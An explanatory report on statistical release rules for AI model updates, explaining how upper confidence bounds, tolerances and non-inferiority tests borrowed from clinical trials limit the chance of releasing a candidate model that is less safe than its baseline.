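# Confidence bounds on safety loss when a model update is compared with its baseline

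## What is being measured when an update is compared with a baseline?

An upper confidence bound on safety loss is a statistical limit on how much less safe a new version of an AI model may be than the version it would replace. Evaluators need this limit because they can only test the two versions on a sample of inputs, and results vary somewhat from sample to sample. Clinical researchers use the same method to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. Its use for model updates is recent, and much of the work is in preprints from 2026.

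An update can make a model considerably less safe even when nobody set out to change how it handles harmful requests. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that a light form of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) raised the average share of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31% across its benchmarks. Safety can also fall when the model's weights stay the same. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that contain many small "expert" networks and send each piece of text through a few of them. Operators can speed up such a model by running fewer experts. When a jailbreak told one of these models, Qwen1.5-MoE, not to refuse, running fewer experts raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 46.6% to 65.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points, so an operator who checked only accuracy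 would have noticed little.

### The decision

The baseline, which some papers call the incumbent, is the model already in use. The candidate is an updated model proposed to replace it. Evaluators give both models the same set of test items, such as requests for help with a crime, and a human or automated judge marks each answer as a failure or not. The developer then releases the candidate or keeps the baseline.

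Releasing an update requires more evidence than keeping the baseline. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release procedure that returns the exact baseline whenever the evidence for the candidate falls short. Keeping the baseline requires no test, since a model cannot be worse than itself, but a comparison cannot show whether the baseline was safe enough in the first place. The paper's experiments cover simulated scores and small digit-recognition networks, not language models, but a developer of language models faces the same choice.

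### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators give the baseline and the candidate the same 1,000 harmful prompts. The baseline gives 20 unsafe answers and the candidate gives 24. The table shows how these failures overlap.

| | Candidate unsafe | Candidate safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline unsafe | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Baseline safe | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

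Both models fail on 14 prompts. Only the candidate fails on another 10, and only the baseline fails on another 6. These 16 prompts, on which only one model fails, are the discordant items. An evaluation has a paired design when both models answer the same items and the evaluators take the difference item by item.

The candidate's observed failure rate is 2.4% and the baseline's 2.0%. The difference, 0.4 percentage points, is the point estimate of the degradation. (In relative terms the candidate fails 20% more often, which sounds a good deal worse. Everything below is in percentage points.)

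The degradation is the candidate's true failure rate minus the baseline's, and nobody observes it. A model's true failure rate is its average over the whole population of prompts from which the test prompts were drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and asks what the average score over that population would be. If the evaluators had drawn another 1,000 prompts from the same population, they might have counted 19 failures against 27, or 23 against 21, even though neither model had changed.

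Miller separates two sources of chance, the draw of the prompts and the randomness in a model's answer to any given prompt. The second can persist even when evaluators try to remove it. Potraghloo and colleagues had their models always pick the most likely next token, then reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order. The share of harmful answers still changed by as much as 2.75 points across 84 such comparisons, because computation in batches on graphics chips is not exactly reproducible.

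A degradation is therefore always specific to a particular population of items. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but more often on part of another, BeaverTails. These results can both be right because they describe different populations, and even the most careful statistical analysis of the SORRY-Bench results would not have revealed the increase on BeaverTails.

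### From the point estimate to the remaining margin

The standard error measures how much a point estimate typically differs from the true value when evaluators repeat the test on fresh items. In the example, it is about 0.4 points, as large as the point estimate.

The upper confidence bound allows for this scatter. Evaluators compute it from the data by a method whose result falls below the true degradation in at most a stated share of repetitions, commonly 5%. For the 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 1.06 points, which depends on the 16 discordant prompts and the sample size. The observed loss is 0.4 points, but the data are also compatible with a true loss two and a half times as large.

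Whether 1.06 points is acceptable depends on the tolerance, the largest degradation that the developer will accept. Clinical researchers call it the non-inferiority margin. The developer has to fix it before testing, on grounds independent of the results. In the example it is 1.2 points. One reason to accept some loss is that a tolerance of zero in both directions would require proof that the two models are exactly equal. *Through the looking glass*, an article on the logic of non-inferiority trials, points out that such proof would need an infinite sample.

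A non-inferiority test passes the candidate only if the upper confidence bound lies below the tolerance. The remaining margin is the distance between them:

remaining margin = tolerance − upper confidence bound = 1.2 − 1.06 = 0.14 points.

The candidate passes only narrowly. Subtracting the point estimate rather than the bound from the tolerance would give a margin of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points and make the pass look comfortable. If two more prompts had defeated only the candidate, 12 instead of 10, the bound would have risen to about 1.30 and the developer would have kept the baseline, even though the point estimate would have been 0.6, half the tolerance.

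A negative remaining margin means that the test has not shown the candidate to be within tolerance. It does not establish that the candidate is outside tolerance, because the sample may have been too small to show that it is within.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% bound does not mean that this candidate's degradation has a 95% probability of being below 1.06 points, though it is natural to read it that way. The difference matters for anyone who signs off on a release.

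The 95% describes the method. Imagine that evaluators repeat the whole exercise many times, each time drawing 1,000 new prompts, testing the same two models and computing a new bound. The bounds will vary: 0.7 in one repetition, 1.5 in the next. The true degradation stays where it is throughout. A valid 95% method produces bounds that lie at or above it in at least 95% of the repetitions. In practice evaluators run the test once and get one number, 1.06, which either is above the true degradation or is not, and nothing in the data tells them which. (The simple formula behind the 1.06 is also an approximation for large samples, so with so few failures its 5% error rate is itself approximate.)

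This property is enough to limit mistakes. A candidate whose true degradation exceeds 1.2 points can pass only if its bound falls below 1.2, and therefore below its true degradation. With a valid 95% method, that happens in at most 5% of repetitions. The probability of releasing such a candidate, called a false release, is therefore at most 5%, provided that the developer chose the candidate without looking at its results on these prompts. The limit no longer holds if the developer tries many candidates on the same prompts and releases whichever one passes.

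But the same property does not give the share of released models that are safe. If a careless team submits 100 different candidates, each for its own release decision on fresh prompts and each with a true degradation just above 1.2 points, about five will pass by chance. All of these released models will be outside the tolerance, even though the test has worked correctly. A careful team whose 100 candidates are all within the tolerance will release only acceptable models using the same test. The share of releases that are safe therefore depends on which candidates are submitted, and the 1,000 prompts contain no information about that. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee is "not a posterior probability for the observed model" and that it does not bound the error rate among the upgrades the developer releases.

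A developer who wants a probability for this particular candidate can use Bayesian statistics, which combines the test data with a prior, a statement of how likely various degradations were before the test. The result is a credible interval, which can be read as having the stated probability of containing the true degradation. The interval depends partly on the prior, and a developer who wants to ship the model may not be the best person to choose the prior.

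### One-sided and two-sided intervals

Researchers often report a two-sided interval instead of a single bound. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.26 to 1.06 points. The negative end would mean the candidate is slightly safer than the baseline.

The upper end is 1.06, as before, because the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval also serves as a one-sided 95% upper bound. A two-sided 90% interval misses the true value in 10% of repetitions, and the usual construction splits these misses evenly between intervals that lie entirely too low and intervals that lie entirely too high. A release decision can err in the dangerous direction only when the interval lies too low, so an evaluator who ignores the lower end faces this error in only 5% of repetitions.

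By the same reasoning, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound. In the example it is about 1.18 points, which leaves a margin of roughly 0.02. So "95%" alone is ambiguous, and in a close case the difference between the two bounds can take up most of the margin. Simulations in *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin*, a paper on clinical trials, confirm the arithmetic. Tests with one-sided 95% intervals wrongly passed an inferior treatment about 5% of the time, and tests with two-sided 95% intervals did so about 2.5% of the time.

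The 90% convention is common in medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which borrows the method to compare a detection model's accuracy between groups, cites the CAP-IT trial of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. To pass, the treatment needed the upper limit of the two-sided 90% interval to be below 8 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed.

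Potraghloo and colleagues apply the same rule to refusals, with a tolerance of 3 points. Their repair for the loss of refusals runs all the experts at the start of each response. They compared three repaired models with the originals on 889 fresh harmful requests, and fixed the analysis before generating any answers. Two models passed, with point estimates of 0.6 and 0.8 points. The third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, had a point estimate of 2.6 points but failed because the upper end of its interval was not below 3. On an earlier set of 472 prompts, another of the three, OLMoE, showed a rise of 1.27 points, with an interval from −0.60 to 3.23, which extends above the tolerance.

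That last interval contains zero, as does the one in the 1,000-prompt example, but neither shows that the two models are equally safe. The OLMoE interval also contains 3, and the data don't justify choosing zero over 3.

### Which way the difference runs

Papers differ in the measure they use and the order in which they subtract. In this report, degradation is the candidate's failure rate minus the baseline's, so a positive number means the candidate is worse, and the requirement is an upper bound below the tolerance. Many machine-learning papers instead use a score where higher is better and subtract the baseline's score from the candidate's. A positive number then means the candidate is better, and the requirement is a lower bound above minus the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues do this, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) also relies on a lower bound when it compares a candidate with a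 reference model on the same data. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* also uses a score where higher is better, but it subtracts the new service's score from the control's, so the requirement is again an upper bound.

The requirement is the same in each case. Let the safety score be the percentage of prompts that a model handles safely, 98.0 for the baseline and 97.6 for the candidate:

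| What the evaluator computes | Point estimate | Bound | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, candidate minus baseline | +0.4 | upper, +1.06 | below +1.2 |
| Safety score, candidate minus baseline | −0.4 | lower, −1.06 | above −1.2 |
| Safety score, baseline minus candidate | +0.4 | upper, +1.06 | below +1.2 |

Changing the sign of the difference makes the interval's upper end its lower end, but the remaining margin is 0.14 points in every row. A reader can therefore convert a lower bound in another paper to an upper bound by multiplying everything by −1. The multiplier on the standard error may also differ. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, bases its decisions on the score difference minus 2.776 standard errors, whereas the example above uses about 1.645. The study's multiplier is larger because it estimates the scatter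 from only five training runs and uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval.

The main danger in translating is keeping the minus sign but using the wrong end of the interval. In the second row, the upper end is +0.26, well above the threshold of −1.2. Zhang and colleagues warn against a release rule that uses the upper end this way, because a smaller, noisier test would raise it and make the candidate easier to release.

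## Why release on an upper bound and not on the observed difference?

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for deciding whether to release an update based on both models' test results. The table restates the rules in terms of degradation and applies each to the results from the 1,000 prompts, where the tolerance is 1.2 points and the 90% interval runs from −0.26 to 1.06.

| Rule | Release the candidate if | The 1,000 prompts |
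|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | the observed degradation is within tolerance | 0.4, release |
| No detected harm | the lower confidence bound is within tolerance | −0.26, release |
| Upper bound | the upper confidence bound is within tolerance | 1.06, release |

All three rules release this candidate. They start to disagree when the candidate is worse or the test is smaller.

A team follows the no-detected-harm rule when it tests for significant regressions and ships if it finds none. Some teams may test against zero instead of the tolerance, so any significant loss blocks the release. This is stricter but has the same flaw.

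### What noise does to each rule

Suppose the observed loss were 2.0 points, well past the tolerance of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.4. The lower bound would be 1.34, still above the tolerance, so the no-detected-harm rule would block the candidate. If the evaluators had used only a quarter as many prompts and observed the same loss, the standard error would double to 0.8, the lower bound would drop to 0.68, and the candidate would pass. The developer would release the candidate because they knew less about it, so a team in a hurry could exploit the rule by testing less.

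Unlike the no-detected-harm rule, the upper-bound rule makes release harder when the estimate is less precise. An observed loss of 0.4 points passes when the standard error is 0.4, but with a standard error of 0.8 the upper bound rises to 1.72 and the developer keeps the baseline. The point-estimate rule gives the same answer in both cases because it ignores the standard error. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer presumes that the candidate is unacceptable until the data prove otherwise, whereas under the no-detected-harm rule the developer presumes that it is acceptable.

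The no-detected-harm rule repeats a mistake that doctors have long made. Altman and Bland (1995) complained that researchers call a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, as though it had shown that no difference exists. *Null regions*, a paper on statistical inference, describes the opposite case, in which a treatment is significantly worse but only trivially so. With 10,000 prompts, an observed loss of 0.4 points would have an interval from about 0.19 to 0.61. A significance test against zero would block this candidate, even though the data place its loss at about half the tolerance or less. A candidate with a small loss is therefore more likely to pass this test if it is evaluated on fewer prompts.

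### How often a bad candidate gets through

Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens to a candidate whose true loss is 0.20 on the score scale, four times the tolerance of 0.05. They assume that the observed loss is normally distributed around the true loss, with a standard error of 0.10.

A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the observed loss, here 0.1645. The no-detected-harm rule blocks the candidate only if the observed loss exceeds 0.05 + 0.1645 = 0.2145. This is slightly more than the true loss of 0.20, so the candidate passes with probability 0.558. Under the upper-bound rule, the observed loss must be below 0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.1145. The candidate would have to appear better than the baseline by more than 0.11 when it is really worse by 0.20, which has a probability of about 0.00083.

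The same model gives release probabilities for the point-estimate rule and for other standard errors:

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | 35.4% | 89.8% | 2.2% |

The pass rate rises with the noise in all three columns, because this candidate can pass only by luck and a lucky result is more likely in a noisier test. As the noise grows, the rate approaches 50% for the point estimate, 95% for no detected harm and 5% for the upper bound. Under the upper-bound rule, noise makes a good candidate less likely to pass. A candidate that exactly matches the baseline passes about 80% of the time when the standard error is 0.02 and about 13% of the time when it is 0.10.

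Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that is only just unacceptable. They gave it a true loss of 0.022 on one slice (a predefined subset of the test items), against a tolerance of 0.02, and a true gain of 0.08 on every other slice. Each slice had 512 observations, and they ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices. Every release was therefore a mistake:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
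|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Upper bound | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The point-estimate rule does little better than chance here because the standard error, about 0.009, is more than four times the candidate's excess over the tolerance. The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as slices are added because, in this simulation, it then requires stronger evidence of harm on each slice. This is the usual precaution against false alarms, but it makes a harmful candidate more likely to reach users. The upper-bound rule stays under its 5% target.

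The 99.7% is less alarming than it looks, because a loss of 0.022 is hardly worse than the 0.02 that the developer had agreed to accept. But a normal approximation to the same set-up suggests that the no-detected-harm rule would also allow larger losses, which matter more. If the true loss on the bad slice were 0.05, the approximation implies that the rule would release the candidate in about 3% of trials with one slice and about a third of trials with 32.

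When safety is at stake, releasing a bad update is usually worse than rejecting a good one. Users bear the harm from a bad release, and the developer may not be able to undo it, whereas a developer who rejects a good update can test it again on more data. If the two errors were equally harmful, and the developer had no prior reason to expect either a good or a bad update, it would be sensible to use the observed difference to decide which was more likely and act on that.

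### Evidence from real updates

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measures how often an apparent gain disappears on new data. It is a single-author preprint about models for tabular data, such as patient records, and it measures predictive performance, not safety. For each decision on a two-class task, a search picked the best of 173 variants of a model by its score on validation data. The "naive rule" accepted the winner if it beat the current model by any amount. Sunaryono then scored the accepted updates on data that neither the search nor the decision had used, and counted an update as a false improvement if it did not score higher than the current model. Ties count because replacing a model has its own costs and risks.

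On 11 datasets that Sunaryono had not used to develop the method, 19.1% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements. The proposed rule, BRIDGE, reduced this to 1.1%. Across five collections of data, 38% to 64% of the updates that the naive rule accepted with an observed gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those with a gain above two points.

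BRIDGE differs from the naive rule in three ways. It tests an update on data not used to choose it, uses a lower bound on the gain instead of the observed gain, and requires that bound to exceed half a point. Sunaryono also tried each change separately on the 11 datasets. The lower bound alone cut false improvements from 19.1% to 7.0%, separate data alone cut them to 10.8%, and the half-point minimum alone cut them to 10.2%. The lower bound gave the largest reduction in four of the five collections and tied for the largest in the other. This is the most direct evidence here for using a bound, although it is not a true confidence bound. Sunaryono computes it by resampling the test results 20,000 times without repeating the search, and describes it as "a decision statistic rather than a confidence bound".

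The clinical results are weaker evidence, although they look even better. On 12 tasks built from existing medical records and health surveys, 20.0% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted. But all of the naive rule's false improvements came from two of the six data sources, and a comparison across sources found no significant reduction (p = 0.17). Sunaryono had also run the same tasks earlier with a different performance measure, and that run failed one of the study's own criteria.

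BRIDGE is stricter than a non-inferiority test. It requires proof that the candidate is better than the baseline by more than half a point (a tolerance of −0.5), so a candidate that only equals the baseline will almost always fail. That makes sense for an update whose only purpose is higher accuracy. If an update brings some other benefit, such as lower cost, a safety check only needs to rule out an unacceptable loss.

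### Where the rule comes from

The upper-bound rule comes from medicine. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, researchers cannot ethically give some patients a placebo, so they compare the new treatment with the existing one. In 1982 the statistician William Blackwelder proposed reversing the usual test for such trials. Researchers start from the hypothesis that the standard treatment is better by more than an acceptable amount, and must use the data to reject it. The title of *Through the looking glass* refers partly to this reversal, in which the "null" hypothesis is that there is a difference.

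The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now recommends this approach in its guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). One example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the standard drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points over streptokinase. The trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

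That guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly leaves out safety. The FDA's guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), which covers the cardiovascular risks of new diabetes drugs, is a closer precedent for a limit on harm. According to FDA slides for a later advisory meeting, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval. To conclude that the drug caused no unacceptable increase in risk, the company had to get that upper end below 1.3, which it could do with a further trial after approval. A drug with no observed increase in risk could still fail if the company had tested too few patients.

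The history of this requirement also shows that such a rule can lead companies to run large trials to rule out a danger that may not exist. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, none of the cardiovascular trials found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), and some found a reduced risk. FDA (2020) then announced a draft replacement for the 2008 guidance. In 2008, though, nobody knew whether the danger existed, and the trials that found a benefit led the FDA to approve some of the drugs for preventing cardiovascular deaths.

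Researchers in reinforcement learning reached a similar rule. They often have to train a new policy (a strategy for choosing actions) on records of what an older policy did. The new policy can look better than the old one only because the records contain too few examples of some actions. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a method that limits the probability of returning a policy that performs below a chosen level. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines the goal as a guarantee, with high probability, that the new policy performs better than the baseline.

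Laroche's earlier method, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), copies the baseline wherever the data are too uncertain. Nadjahi and colleagues instead limit the size of each change, with a tighter limit where the uncertainty is greater. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the method to baselines that were human behaviour and have to be estimated from records. A developer replacing a language model usually has a cruder choice between the whole candidate and the whole baseline.

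The upper-bound rule protects against having too little data, but it does not correct for a test that cannot distinguish the models. Senn (1993), in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, argued that reversing the hypotheses does not fix a medical trial that could not have detected a difference between the treatments. Similarly, if the test prompts are so easy that both models refuse every one, there are no discordant items, and with enough such prompts any candidate passes.

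### What the rule costs when data are scarce

The upper-bound rule also blocks some good updates, especially when the test is small. Suppose a candidate's true degradation is 0.4 points, a third of the tolerance. On the 1,000-prompt test, with a standard error of 0.4 points, it would fail in about 36% of repetitions. With only 250 prompts, it would fail in about 74%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a candidate truly 0.01 better than the baseline, with a tolerance of 0.02. On a single slice, it passed in 48% of trials with 128 observations, 96% with 512 and nearly all with 2,048.

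Their experiments with real networks went worse. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice, and set a tolerance of 3 percentage points. In five runs they continued training on only the digits 0 to 4, which reduced average accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%, and then blended the old and new weights to produce candidates about as accurate as the baseline. In five more runs they continued training on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy to 95.9%, and the blended candidates also did better than the baseline on average. Every candidate failed in all ten runs, so the procedure kept the baseline each time.

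The test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit, too few for any candidate to pass. Zhang and colleagues computed their bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the images are independent and the scores lie in a known range. With 36 images, it adds 40.8 points to the observed loss. To pass, a candidate would have needed an observed gain of about 38 points on every digit. The baseline was already more than 90% accurate, so even a perfect network would have failed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the added allowance to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

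Some of this is due to the formula, which is very conservative, but these candidates would have failed under a less conservative method too. Even if the two networks had agreed on all 36 images of a digit, an exact 95% upper bound on the loss would have been about 8 points. Developers should do this calculation before testing, because a test that no candidate can pass gives no information about the one being tested.

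BRIDGE also missed many worthwhile updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted 59.5 updates that truly gained more than half a point, while BRIDGE accepted 24.9, less than half as many.

### When keeping the baseline is unsafe

The usual reply is that users keep the baseline model after a failed test, and the developer can collect more data or build a better candidate. Zhang and colleagues recommend this rather than switching to the no-detected-harm rule.

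This reply depends on the baseline being safe enough to keep, which it may not be. Someone may publish a jailbreak that works on it, or the developer may connect it to new tools that make old failures more dangerous. Each week the baseline stays in use then does harm, and the candidate may fix the problem.

The upper-bound rule can often still allow an urgent repair, because a large improvement takes little data to confirm. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds against the baseline on 40 of 100 prompts and against the candidate on 5, with 37 prompts defeating only the baseline and 2 only the candidate. The estimated change in the jailbreak's success rate is −35 points, with an upper bound of about −26, so 100 prompts are enough to show a large gain. It is harder to check that the update has not made the model less safe in other ways. Ruling out a loss of 1.2 points on ordinary harmful requests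 may take a thousand prompts or more, and the developer may not have time to collect them.

In that situation the developer has to weigh a proven reduction in one kind of failure against a possible increase in others, and the rule does not determine how. The developer can accept a larger tolerance on the less urgent slices, provided that it sets the tolerance before seeing the results. It can also restrict the baseline while the test continues, for example by switching off the tools that make the jailbreak dangerous.

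A candidate can pass the comparison and still be unsafe if the baseline is unsafe. The FDA warns that showing a new drug is nearly as good as the standard drug is meaningless if the standard drug had no effect in the trial. If a baseline model fails on 40% of prompts, a candidate that is at most 1.2 percentage points worse is not safe either. The developer therefore needs to limit the candidate's own failure rate as well as the difference. If neither model meets the limit on failure rate, the developer can only restrict or withdraw the service.

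## How large a loss may be tolerated, and with what confidence?

A candidate whose safety loss has an upper bound of 1.06 points passes if the tolerance is 1.2 points and fails if it is 1.0. The test data give no reason to prefer either tolerance, so the developer has to choose on other grounds. Common grounds are the harm that would be acceptable in use, a share of some earlier gain, a conventional figure, and the smallest difference the test can detect.

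### Four ways to set the tolerance

The most direct way to set a tolerance is to decide how many more unsafe answers would be acceptable and divide by the number of requests. If a service receives 50,000 requests a month for help with petty fraud, and the developer would accept at most 500 more unsafe answers, the tolerance is 1 percentage point. If it also receives 10,000 requests a month about weapons, and the developer would accept at most 5 more, the tolerance for those is 0.05 percentage points. The conversion is rough, since test prompts are often harder than the ones users send, but the developer has to state how much harm it is accepting.

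Medical regulators treat side effects similarly. One example is the FDA's limit of 1.3 on the risk ratio for diabetes drugs. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) lists "non-inferior safety" as a possible trial aim, which means proving that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction.

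Trials of whether a drug works usually preserve a share of an earlier gain instead. The FDA calls the standard drug's whole proven effect M1 and the largest loss of that effect it will allow M2. For reteplase, M1 was 2.1 points and M2 was half of that, 1.05 points. Researchers need M1 because, without a placebo group, they have to infer from earlier trials that the new drug beats a placebo. A developer can often measure the effect of safety training directly, by testing the model without it. Losing half of a large gain can also cause a lot of harm. If safety training had cut a model's failure rate from 10% to 2%, an update could raise it to 6% and still preserve half of the gain.

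The result also depends on where the gain is measured from. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* compares ways of training image generators. In the strongest existing method, an outside judge scores every image, and the question was whether a method that used the judge far less often was nearly as good. The tolerance was half of the existing method's gain over training with no outside judge, or twice the standard error of the untrained model's score if that was larger. (The paper estimates this standard error by bootstrap, which means resampling the test prompts many times.)

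On DPG-Bench, the existing method scored 79.0 and training without a judge scored 74.5. A new method had to lose less than half of that gap, or 2.25 points, so it had to score above roughly 76.75. But the generator had scored 76.9 before any of this training, and training without a judge had made it worse. A method could therefore meet this requirement and still leave the generator slightly worse than no training at all. The same was true of a second generator, where the threshold was 84.0 and the starting score was 85.0. Methods also had to pass another benchmark, on which the thresholds were a little above the starting scores, and the paper's main method passed under a stricter tolerance too. Still, a developer who copies this rule should measure the gain from a sensible starting point.

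Using a conventional figure as the tolerance is simpler. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored at lower precision to make it cheaper to run) performs as well as the original. None of the sources had declared a tolerance, so Singh applied a preregistered tolerance of 2 points of accuracy to all of them. This makes the claims comparable, but a 2-point loss may be trivial in one use and serious in another.

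Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, also used 2 points, for a different reason. The study compares models that choose among options supplied by other software, such as which department should handle a message. With 2,000 test items and accuracy near 95%, each model's score is uncertain by about a point in either direction, and Brom treated 2 points as the smallest difference the comparison could detect. Brom acknowledges that this figure does not reflect how serious an error is, and advises anyone for whom errors are serious to use a smaller one.

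### Tolerances that grow with the noise

If the tolerance is based on what the test can detect, a worse test leads to a larger tolerance, and the effect can be substantial. Suppose a developer always sets the tolerance at twice the standard error of the comparison. The table shows how often a candidate with a true loss of 2 points would pass, using a one-sided 95% bound.

| Standard error | Tolerance of two standard errors | Passes | Passes with a fixed tolerance of 1.2 |
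|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 26% | 2.0% |
| 4.0 | 8.0 | 44% | 3.3% |

With a fixed tolerance, the pass rate for this candidate never exceeds 5%. With the noise-based tolerance, it approaches 64% as the test gets smaller, because the tolerance rises faster than the upper bound. The bound therefore no longer stops a developer from getting a bad candidate released by testing it less.

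In the image-generator study, noise never set the tolerance, because half the gain was larger than twice the standard error in all four comparisons. With a quarter as many prompts, the standard errors would have doubled and noise would have set the tolerance in three of the four. Brom's tolerance was fixed once, so it did not rise with each noisy result, but the same reasoning applied to 500 items would have given a tolerance of about 4 points instead of 2.

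A tolerance far below what the test can detect will block every candidate, as it did with the digit-recognition networks. This is a point in favor of the noise-based approach, but a larger test is a better remedy. The developer should set the tolerance according to the harm, then calculate how many prompts it requires. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. Singh estimates that MMLU comparisons need 962 questions for a tolerance of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. (These sizes give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test if the models are equal. Singh presents them as sizes for a two-sided equivalence test, but the chance of passing that test would be only about 60%.) A developer who cannot run that many prompts can keep the baseline, or openly accept a larger tolerance and justify it in terms of harm.

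### Absolute and relative tolerances

An absolute tolerance is a number of percentage points, and a relative tolerance is a proportion of the baseline's failure rate. They can be equivalent at one failure rate and very different at another:

| Baseline failure rate | Highest rate allowed by 1 point | Highest rate allowed by a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 30% |
| 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.15% |

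A tolerance of 1 percentage point allows 50% more unsafe answers if the baseline fails on 2% of prompts, and eleven times as many if it fails on 0.1%. Failures are often that rare because they are serious and the developer has worked hard to prevent them, so a 1-point tolerance could undo most of that work. European regulators saw the same problem with antibiotics. In 1997 they proposed a margin of 10 points but noted that trials with response rates above 90% might need a smaller one.

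Relative tolerances have the opposite weakness. They are generous to a bad baseline: the 20% model may become unsafe on another 10 prompts in every 100. They are also expensive when failures are rare. If the two models disagree about as often, relative to the failure rate, as in the 1,000-prompt example, ruling out a 50% increase takes about 1,000 prompts for the 2% baseline and about 20,000 for the 0.1% baseline. (Both figures assume that the models are equally safe and that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing.)

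A developer can set both an absolute and a relative limit, for example a rise in the failure rate of no more than 1 percentage point and no more than 50%. The absolute limit prevents a large rise when the baseline already fails often, and the relative limit prevents a low failure rate from multiplying. Using both also helps if the baseline turns out to be safer than expected. EMA warns that a margin fixed in advance may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently from what the researchers assumed. A tolerance of 1.2 points might seem modest against an expected failure rate of 2%, but if the baseline fails on only 0.2% of the new prompts, it allows the update to fail seven times as often.

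### Zero tolerance and severity

A tolerance of zero requires the upper bound on the safety loss to be below zero, so the candidate must be shown to be safer than the baseline. A candidate that is exactly as safe as the baseline passes at most 5% of the time, however many prompts the test has. On the 1,000-prompt test, a candidate would have to eliminate about half of the baseline's failures to have an 80% chance of passing. Like BRIDGE's half-point requirement, a zero tolerance suits only an update meant to improve what the test measures.

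With any tolerance above zero, a candidate can pass even when the test has shown it to be slightly worse than the baseline, as the FDA's guidance illustrates. These losses can add up if several releases in a row each use part of the tolerance. The EMA adds that meeting the margin does not guarantee a favourable decision, because regulators still weigh the treatment's benefits against its risks. A developer whose test has demonstrated a small loss should likewise weigh it against what users gain from the update.

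A single tolerance for all failures is too crude. If a candidate gives ten fewer insulting answers but five more sets of instructions for making a weapon, its overall failure rate falls. Separate tolerances, such as 1 percentage point for insults and 0.05 for weapons, would catch this if the test had enough prompts of each kind. For the most serious failures, the developer can also add a rule that doesn't depend on statistics. If the candidate gives dangerous instructions on even one prompt that the baseline refused, the developer stops the release until someone has examined the answer. This rule will sometimes block a candidate because of chance, but that may be better than missing a real increase in such failures.

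### The confidence level

A candidate whose true safety loss equals the tolerance is released about 5% of the time with a one-sided 95% confidence bound and 2.5% of the time with a 97.5% bound. The FDA and EMA normally use 97.5% (the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval), as does Brom, while Singh uses 95%. Neither level follows from statistical theory. Choosing 95% over 97.5% doubles the rate of false releases at the tolerance but allows a test about a fifth smaller.

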